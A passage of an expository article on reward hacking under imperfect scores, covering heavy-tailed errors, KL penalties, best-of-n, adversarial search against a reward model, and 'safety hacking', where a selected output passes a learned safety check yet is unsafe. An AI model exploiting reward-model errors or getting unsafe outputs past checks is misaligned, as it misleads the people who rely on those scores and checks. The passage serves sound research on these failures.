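| Above 1,000 | 10^(−9) | 0.01 | 15 | 0.15 nats |
| Above 1,000,000 | 10^(−18) | 0.00001 | 15 | 0.0003 nats |

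Both planners have much higher average scores than the prior, but their outputs are worth no more than the prior's. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.0003 nats could add at most about 0.02 to the average. The planner in the second row multiplies some probabilities by 10^13, so best-of-n would need at least ten trillion draws to imitate it. Limiting the number of draws therefore prevents such large increases in probability, while limiting the KL divergence allows them.

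The exact planner is undefined when the scores are heavy-tailed, because Z is infinite at every temperature. In a finite world Z is finite, but a few extreme errors can still account for nearly all of it.

Heavy-tailed errors also remove the benefit of selecting high-scoring histories. Kwa and colleagues consider a planner that picks at random among histories scoring above a threshold, much as a quantilizer does. If X is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average real worth of the chosen history returns to the prior's average as the threshold rises. Almost all extremely high scores come from large errors, so the score no longer indicates which histories are good. A quantilizer's bound on expected harm would still hold, but a very small q would add risk without raising average real worth above the prior's.

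Light-tailed errors are much less harmful if they are independent of real worth. When both follow bell curves with the same variance, half of any gain in the score is a gain in real worth. Under these assumptions, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise real worth without limit, if real worth has no upper bound.

The errors must be independent of real worth, not just average zero at every level of it. In their counterexample, real worth follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Plans with real worth between −1 and 1 have random errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other plans have correct scores. The highest scores nearly always belong to mediocre plans with large positive errors, so selecting for a high score brings the average real worth back to zero.

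Designers can remove heavy tails by capping the score, as the bound U* = 20 does in the twenty-choice problem. Capping is harmful when real worth is itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would ignore the difference between large and enormous losses if its score had a lower limit.

### What reward models do in practice

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when language models optimize against an imperfect reward model. As the KL divergence from the original model grew, the reward model's score kept rising, but a separate measure of quality improved at first and then declined. Researchers call this overoptimization. Heavy-tailed errors could have caused overoptimization, so Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two publicly available reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters.

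Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the scores. The scores of 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 2 roughly followed a bell curve. The scores of 30,000 strings of random tokens were also consistent with light tails, although the results for one of the two models were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the decline Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed arose because the errors were related to real quality.

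They also searched for text that the larger reward model would score too highly, with a method for finding adversarial inputs. The best result scored 2.24, while Llama 2's own texts averaged 0.33, but the chance of Llama 2 writing it was about e^(−1340). Finding it by drawing from Llama 2 would take more than 1,900 bits of search. Even the exact planner, with Llama 2 as its prior, would almost never choose it at any T above 0.0015. This supports cfoster0's bet about the faces, at least for this text. However, the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2,000 possible texts, and some of the others might score much higher or be much easier to reach.

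The location of an error can matter more than its size, as Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, shows with an exact calculation for five possible outputs:

| Output | Prior probability | Real worth | Score, rare outputs overrated | Score, common output overrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
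| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A single draw from the prior is worth 0.31 on average. When the rare outputs are overrated, the exact planner's average rises to 0.67 as the temperature drops to about 0.17, then falls to 0.40 at 0.05. Best-of-n reaches a slightly higher average of 0.68 with eight draws, but falls to 0.29 with 100 draws, which is worse than a single draw, and approaches 0.10 with thousands.

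When the common output is overrated, both methods lower the average worth even with a little search. Choosing the better-scoring of two draws, which is one bit of search, reduces it from 0.31 to 0.18. A generator that stays close to familiar outputs doesn't prevent this, because the overrated output is the most familiar one.

Wahi also shows that a smaller KL divergence doesn't always mean less exposure to errors. Suppose three outputs are equally likely under the prior and the second one's score is too high. A planner that gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 is 0.28 nats from the prior and picks the overrated output only 15% of the time. Another planner is 0.013 nats from the prior but picks it 40% of the time.

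When scoring errors follow a bell curve, best-of-n can be more vulnerable to them than sampling at a fixed temperature. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) compares best-of-n with a variant that limits how much its choices reveal about the private data behind the reward model. As the number of draws grows, the average error of best-of-n's choice increases without limit, while the variant's approaches σ_r²/σ, where σ_r is the standard deviation of the errors and σ is a setting of the method. The target distribution would have the same average error if its temperature were σ. With σ_r = 1 and σ = 0.5, the variant's limit is 2, which best-of-n passes at about 30 draws if all the outputs are equally good.

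Adding a separate safety check introduces another function whose errors the planner can exploit. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-$N$ Inference-time Scaling* (2026) considers a planner that discards outputs rejected by a learned check, then picks the highest-scoring one left. "Safety hacking" occurs when the chosen output passes the check but is actually unsafe. The risk depends on how often the prior produces such outputs and how their reward scores compare with those of safe outputs. If the unsafe outputs that pass tend to score highest, drawing more candidates can make the planner select them much more often, even if the check rarely fails.

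Faulty scores have also lowered accuracy in experiments, including Huang and colleagues' test of best-of-n on school mathematics. But the pattern of overoptimization varies. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, as Wahi summarizes it, describes conditions under which real worth improves throughout, rises and then falls, declines from the start, or declines and then recovers.

Wang and colleagues tested whether a small set of correct answers can be used to set how much a planner relies on its scores. They paired LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, with an artificial reward that picked the right answer at a set rate. The questions came from ScienceQA and had at most five options, so the planner could sample exactly. It weighted each answer by p^α exp(βr), where p is the model's probability for that answer and r is the reward. They chose α and β using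 200 questions with known answers, then tested the planner on 4,041 others.

Without the reward, LLaVA was right 63.4% of the time when it sampled its answers and 66.1% when it always took the most likely one. A planner that followed only the reward was as accurate as the reward, so with a reward that was right 30% of the time, it would have been less than half as accurate as LLaVA alone. With the tuned values, the planner generally did at least as well as either the model or the reward alone. When the reward was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate for guessing, the best β was negative, which made answers with a high reward less likely to be chosen.

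In a second test, on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, they drew up to 200 solutions from one language model and scored them with a weighted combination of four models' confidence. They call this method SLOP, for "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool". The planner either sampled from the candidates by weighted score or simply took the highest:

| Model writing the solutions | One solution | Best-of-n | SLOP, sampled | SLOP, highest score |
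|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

These are averages over batches of 20 to 200 candidates. Although the best-of-n column uses whichever of several simple scores worked best, SLOP did slightly better with the three weaker models, and its accuracy generally rose more steadily as the number of candidates grew. Best-of-n was well above the single-solution baseline for those models, so there was little overoptimization to correct in this test.

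This kind of calibration works for errors common enough to appear in the calibration data. If a planner drew 200 solutions to each of 200 questions, an error that affects one solution in a million would have about a 4% chance of appearing in the 40,000 solutions.
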